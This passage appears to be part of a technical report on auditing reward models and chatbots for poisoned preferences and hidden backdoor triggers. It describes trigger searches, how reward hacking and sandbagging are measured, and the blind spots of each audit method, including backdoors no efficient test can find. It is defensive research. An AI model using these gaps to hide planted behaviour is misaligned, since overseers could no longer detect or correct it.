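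One scanner detected 36 of 41 chatbots that had been poisoned to give a fixed response to a trigger, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It got the chatbots to reproduce examples they had memorized from the poisoned training data. A reward model outputs only a number, so an auditor can't use this method on it directly.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a poisoned chatbot to name its own trigger. The training rewarded proposals that produced the hidden behaviour and favoured short ones, without using the true trigger. To audit a reward model, the auditor could train a separate language model to write additions to prompts, and reward it for how much each addition changes the candidate's preferences.

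Candidate triggers that fail can still be useful. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a search of a chatbot whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the behaviour, but a person reading them would have known where to look next.

### Topics, tones and personas

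Some triggers are tones or topics rather than specific strings. *GREAT* (2025) studies preference data in which the trigger is an emotional tone such as anger. Hughes and colleagues trained chatbots to speak badly of one named person whenever that person came up, with no special marker in the prompt. They consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection, since a search over tokens can't find it and a defender has to suspect already that this person is the target. The reward for goblins, which applied only under the Nerdy personality, was an accidental case of the same problem.

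Methods for finding this kind of trigger from a known behaviour are still weak. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers by examining language models' internal representations. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they knew the hidden behaviour in advance.

An auditor can instead run the ordinary audit under many conditions. One design uses a language model to rewrite 2,000 prompts, giving each a random topic from a list of 50, a random tone from a list of 10 and a random persona from a list of 20. The persona could be a standing instruction to the chatbot or a description of the user. After best-of-32 sampling, the auditor counts recurring content separately for each topic, tone and persona, so each prompt counts toward three tests.

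Suppose the policy mentions Norvane in 1% of its answers and the candidate adds two standard deviations whenever the prompt contains the trigger. The table gives the number of winners that would mention Norvane.

| Trigger | Prompts with it | Winners that mention Norvane | Expected without a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tone | 200 | 28 | 2 |
| One persona | 100 | 14 | 1 |
| One topic | 40 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
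| One topic in one tone | 4 | 0.6 | 0.04 |

The design would probably reveal a tone or a persona, and might reveal a topic. It would miss a combination of the two. At a base rate of 0.1%, there would be roughly a tenth as many winners, and only the tone would have much chance of standing out.

The list of topics doesn't have to include the attacker's exact choice, because triggers tied to a meaning tend to work for related topics too. Hughes and colleagues trained one chatbot to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden. It also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, who weren't part of the planted trigger, in up to 97% of cases. A sweep that includes American politicians could therefore find a preference tied to one of them. Triggers may generalize less in reward models, so a developer with a particular worry, such as an election or a competitor, should add it to the list by name.

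### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Theoretical work shows that no audit can catch every trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that someone who controls a classifier's training can give it a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. For some constructions, this holds even when the tester can inspect the finished model and the training data. The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, like those used to show that encryption is secure. They cover classifiers, not models that output a score, but there is little reason to think that reward models are immune.

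Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only contribute comparisons can't hide a trigger in this way. For the attack to work, ordinary training has to learn the rule that separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. The argument covers poisoned preference data, including the step from reward model to policy.

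Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of rules that depended on a secret known only to the attacker. With the easier kind, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. With the harder kind, both stayed at chance.

The main difficulty for an auditor is getting labelled examples. Kaneko assumes that the defender has them but acknowledges that an attacker can make them hard to collect by using a rare or disguised trigger. A developer who kept the preference data has the attacker's examples, but they are unlabelled and mixed in with tens of thousands of honest ones. The word counts and rescoring tests are meant to pick them out. A company that downloads a reward model from a stranger has no such data, and the stranger may have controlled the whole training process, which is the situation the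 2022 proofs describe.

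## What an audit costs and what a clean result rules out

No audit can catch every planted preference, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on an audit and how far to trust a clean result. Most of the expense is people's time, because an audit uses little compute compared with a full training run.

### Compute

The budgets in this table are illustrative. They use the sizes from the earlier examples, with answers of about 400 tokens.

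| Method | Budget | Answers generated | Scorings | Other compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 2,000 prompts | 64,000 | 64,000 | None |
| Comparison with a reference | The same stored answers | 0 | 64,000 | A second reward model |
| Short reinforcement-learning run | 200 updates of 256 answers | 51,200 | 51,200 | 200 gradient updates |
| One-token scan | 20 questions, 256,000 tokens | 0 | 5.1 million, short | None |
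| Greedy coordinate gradient | 20 searches of 1,000 rounds | 0 | 5.1 million, short | 20,000 gradient computations |
| List of names | 100,000 names in 100 contexts | 0 | 10 million, short | None |
| Possible trigger phrases | 1,000 phrases, stored answers | 0 | 64 million | None |

The one-token scan scores 80 times as many answers as best-of-32 but probably takes less compute. All the answers to a question share their opening text, so the hardware can process that text once and then only a few new tokens per answer. The scan's 5.1 million answers, at five tokens each, contain about as much text as best-of-32's 64,000 answers at 400 tokens each, and no model has to generate the scan's answers.

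*Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a large reinforcement-learning run whose reward comes from a language model's internal features. Its first 300 steps used 32,768 answers each, or 9.8 million in all, about 150 times as many as the best-of-32 audit. Collecting the rewards took 12.4 hours on 128 H200 GPUs, or about $3,800 at $2.40 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, scoring the audit's 64,000 answers would cost about $25. Scoring with a conventional reward model would cost a different amount, and neither dollar figure includes the other costs of a run, such as updating the policy.

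Using a strong language model as a judge costs far more. The same project estimated that web searches alone would have cost $344,000 if Gemini 2.5 Pro had checked every answer. Judging was also the main expense for Wang and colleagues, whose search found the triple-space preference, and they studied only one family of reward models because of the price of calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor can save money by using the candidate's scores to make a shortlist and the judge only to check it.

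### People and false alarms

Reading all 2,000 winners would take 40 hours and, at $50 an hour, cost $2,000, or 80 times as much as scoring the answers. Counting phrases first reduces the reading to a list of leads, and following up 20 leads for 15 minutes each takes five hours.

False alarms are a bigger problem when few reward models are poisoned. Suppose a company audits 1,000 candidates, 10 of which have a planted preference, and the audit catches 80% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. It raises 107 alarms, 99 of them false. Of the 893 candidates that pass, two are poisoned, so passing lowers the chance that a candidate is poisoned from 1% to about 0.2%.

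Auditors who expect to find a problem often report one that isn't there. In one experiment in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind auditor read a language model's answers and either described its hidden quirk or concluded that it had none. When a quirk-free model was instructed not to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely concluded that it had no quirk. Its most common mistake was to report a vague, harmless goal that would fit almost any model. The equivalent in a reward-model audit would be a finding that the candidate gives high scores to polite and confident answers.

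Clean models can also have real weaknesses that resemble planted ones, as the trigger searches showed. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on detecting backdoors, lists false positives from these natural weaknesses as a primary concern.

### When the content never appears

Suppose the auditor searches all 64,000 answers for Norvane and finds no mention. As with the detection limit for best-of-n, the chance of this result at a base rate of p is (1−p)ᴺ for N independent answers. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest base rate that is still reasonably consistent with finding nothing:

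$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If an audit with N = 64,000 finds nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that the base rate is below about 0.005%, or 1 answer in 21,000.

The draws are not fully independent, though, because each prompt supplies 32 of them. Suppose the policy mentions Norvane only in answers to one kind of question, and always does so there. The audit would then find a mention only if at least one of the 2,000 prompts is that kind of question, so the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is 32 times weaker. The true bound is somewhere between the two. An auditor who mainly wants to know the base rate should therefore draw one answer to each of 64,000 different prompts.

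Small changes to a prompt can matter too. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reworded 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models, and in some cases the probability of a harmful answer changed by several orders of magnitude. They also showed that checking one answer per question can miss most of the harmful behavior. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 1.6% of the original questions harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer, but it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 attempts per question.

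The auditor has learned only that the base rate is low. The candidate never scored an answer that mentions Norvane, so the audit gives no information about the bonus. The main run will produce many more answers. If the base rate is just below the limit, the 9.8 million answers in the run above would include about 460 mentions even without reinforcement. At that base rate, with a bonus ten times the penalty weight β, the best policy under the penalized objective would mention Norvane in about half of its answers.

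### When the content appears but rarely wins

A clean result is more informative if the name did appear. In the earlier example with a base rate of 0.1%, two winners should mention Norvane by chance, about five with a bonus of half a standard deviation, and about 11 with a bonus of one standard deviation. If the auditor sees two or fewer, a bonus of one standard deviation is very unlikely, since it would produce that few only about once in 800 audits. A bonus of half a standard deviation would produce that few about once in eight audits, so the auditor can't exclude it.

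That smaller bonus is still dangerous if the main run uses a weak penalty, as in the earlier example with β = 0.05. If the auditor already suspects a name, swapping it in and out of 100 answers is a much better test than checking whether it won.

### Extrapolating from the most susceptible prompts

Researchers who study rare harmful answers have the same difficulty as the auditor, because they test a few thousand prompts while users send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the risk at large scale from the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample of prompts. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that one answer to it shows a chosen behaviour. This measure is useful even when no sampled answer shows the behaviour, because researchers can compute the probability of a particular text from the model.

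1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each of a few hundred or a thousand prompts.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of S(ψ), the fraction of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by a constant factor. Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.001%, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.1%. Then −log p falls from 11.5 to 6.9, a factor of 0.6. Extrapolating from only 1,000 tested prompts, the auditor gets 1.6% for the top 1 in 10,000 and 8.3% for the top 1 in 100,000.

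Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on whether language models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. Forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of settings, forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the prompts, instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

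The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as later prompts, and that the straight line continues beyond the data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that the second assumption fails for several common distributions, including the normal distribution. The forecast can also be far too low if some kind of task is too rare to appear in the test set, because the line describes only the other tasks.

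In a reward-model audit, the method could estimate how likely the starting policy is to write "Norvane" in response to the most susceptible of the millions of prompts in the main run. This should carry over because it involves only an ordinary language model and a piece of text. A developer could use the estimate to judge whether training is likely to encounter the name, but would have to discover the name and its bonus some other way. Extrapolating from the candidate's own highest scores wouldn't help much either, because if no sampled answer contains the planted content, the line is fitted only to scores from other kinds of answer. Neither use appears to have a published test on reward models.

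### Forcing the content and reweighting

The other way to study rare content is to make it common and then correct for having done so. Importance sampling draws answers from a second model q that writes the content often, and weights each answer by how much less likely the original policy π₀ was to write it. With k answers y₁ to y_k, the estimated base rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} C(y_i)\,\frac{\pi_0(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}$$

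where C(y) is 1 if the answer contains the content and 0 otherwise. If the second model is a million times more likely than the policy to write a particular answer about Norvane, that answer counts as one millionth of a mention.

Angell and colleagues made their second model by adding a vector to the target model's internal state that pushed it toward harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights and a judge that can recognize the behaviour.

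EleutherAI, a research group, had less success detecting reward hacking early in training. The researchers fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on coding exploits that could fool an automatic checker, then tested it on other kinds of exploit. To elicit the test exploits, they trained a copy of the model on them and had the copy write out its reasoning. They gave the original model the first words of that reasoning to continue, then reweighted the results to estimate the exploit rates. The table compares these estimates with the rates measured by ordinary sampling.

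| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in a billion | 0.029% |
| 15 | 5 in 100 million | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

While exploits were rare, the estimates were roughly 100 to 100,000 times too low. They became realistic only when exploits were common enough to count directly, and even then some exceeded 100%. The formula is correct on average, but that average depends mostly on a few answers with enormous weights, which a sample usually misses. The forced reasoning was about exploiting the checker from the start, whereas most early exploits came from innocent reasoning that happened to produce bad code. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning in 62.5% of the real exploits contained no exploit-related words.

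The rise in the estimates was more useful than their level. By the second or third checkpoint, it separated all 6 cases in which a type of exploit later exceeded 10% of answers from the 10 in which it didn't. But most of the negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, which made them easy to tell apart, and the researchers used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They conclude that the method can't certify that a training run is safe.

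To confirm a suspected feature, an auditor can rewrite answers to include it, without reweighting, because the paired test measures the reward bonus no matter how improbable the answers are. Wang and colleagues did this with triple spaces, which appeared in 0.0% of their sampled answers and 99.2% of the rewritten ones. The closing phrase "Hope this helps!" went from 0.0% to 99.7%.

Reweighting is useful for the separate question of how often the policy would write the content, but a fixed name allows an easier calculation. At every position in the stored answers, the auditor computes the probability that the policy would write "Norvane" next, then adds up these probabilities and divides by the number of answers. This gives the expected number of mentions per answer. If the probability is one in a billion at each of 400 positions in an answer, the expected rate is 4 mentions in 10 million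 answers, and the auditor would need to sample about 2.5 million answers to see one. The estimate can still be far too low if a few unsampled prompts account for most of the mentions.

Estimating the base rate of content without fixed wording, such as advice to distrust doctors, would require importance sampling with a judge, and the EleutherAI results suggest treating any low estimate with suspicion. Multiplying the base odds by e^(b/β), where b is the measured bonus, would give a forecast for the main run, but this method is untested.

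All of these calculations start with content that the auditor has already named, but one method might be adaptable to unnamed content. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but periodically shift the budget toward partial answers that look more likely, based on the model's internal representations, to lead to the rare event. An auditor could define the event as a score from the candidate above some high threshold, and read the answers that reach it. The search would stay close to text that the policy might write, though nobody seems to have tried it on a reward model.

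### What each method detects and misses

The entries below use the illustrative budgets from the cost table. Bonuses are in standard deviations of ordinary scores unless the entry gives points.

| Method | Base rate of the content | Size of the bonus | Dependence on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | Detects 1%, borderline at 0.1%, misses 0.01% | At 0.1%, detects two and often misses one | Misses triggers absent from its prompts |
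| Short reinforcement-learning run | Unreliable at 0.01% and below | Can amplify a small bonus, but may stop before the rise begins | Can miss a trigger that its prompts include |
| One-token scan | Detects any single token, however rare | Misses a bonus too small to lift a word above ordinary favourites | Tests only the questions in the scan |
| List of names | Detects any name on the list, however rare | Detects about half a point with 100 contexts per name | Tests only those contexts |
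| Greedy coordinate gradient | Doesn't depend on the base rate | Finds large bonuses, but struggles with names of several tokens | Can search prompts as well, but may find accidental weaknesses |
| Rewriting the instructions | Can reach rare content if the scores give a clue | Misses a bonus that hardly changes the average score | Tests only its own prompts |
| Comparison with a reference | Same limit as the search it accompanies | Detects smaller bonuses unless the reference shares them | Can expose triggers in the training comparisons |
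| Possible trigger phrases | Detects 0.1% with the right phrase | Detects two | Misses phrases not on the list |
| Varied topics, tones and personas | Detects 1%, mostly misses 0.1% | Detects two at a base rate of 1% | Detects a tone or persona, perhaps a topic, and misses combinations |

A developer who can run only two of the searches should probably choose best-of-n sampling and a scan of names, because sampling can find common content that nobody suspected and the scan can find rare content that somebody thought to list. None of the methods reliably finds a rare name that isn't on any list and earns its bonus only under a narrow condition, and none can find cryptographic backdoors. An attacker who expects the audit can target what it misses, so developers have good reason to keep their prompts and lists private.

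### The missing test

The entries in the table come from arithmetic and from experiments on parts of the problem. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published blinded test in which auditors had to tell poisoned reward models from clean ones by briefly optimizing against them. The closest work on reward models has other aims. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* covers flattery, length and cheating on code, and Wang and colleagues knew which artificial bonuses they had added.

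Audit results can vary widely in blinded tests on language models. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a red team trained a model with a hidden objective, and three of four investigating teams found it. There was only one model, so the game couldn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes another game, in which investigators received five models. Some deliberately underperformed on tests of ability, and others were harmless decoys. The investigators classified only one of the five correctly.

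Other designs have useful features. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) gives auditors two models and asks which one hides a harmful behaviour. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 chatbots, covering four attack objectives, several poisoning rates and models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. They realistically assume that the defender has neither a known clean model nor matched pairs of clean and poisoned data. By contrast, one auditor prompt in *AuditBench* (2026) states that the model has a planted quirk, which makes it impossible to count false alarms.

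A suitable test for reward models could work as follows:

1. Train 60 clean reward models and 60 poisoned ones. By the 3/N rule, no false alarms among 60 clean models would show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below about 5%. With 20 clean models the limit would be about 15%.
2. Vary the planted preferences by base rate, size of bonus and dependence on the prompt. Train the clean models on different mixtures of ordinary data, so that they have accidental quirks of their own.
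3. Give auditors a fixed compute budget and a fixed number of hours per model, without telling them how many are poisoned. For each model they state whether it is poisoned and, if so, what content it favours.
4. Have a second group do the same with unoptimized answers, to show how much the optimization contributes.
5. Run full reinforcement learning against some of the models that passed, clean and poisoned, and measure how often the planted content appears.

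Training the reward models would be affordable. If each took four hours on eight GPUs, as in the adversarial-training experiments, 120 of them would take 3,840 GPU-hours, or about $9,200 at $2.40 per GPU-hour. The full runs would add much more to the cost, but they are the only way to find out whether the preferences that auditors miss are also the ones the policy fails to learn.
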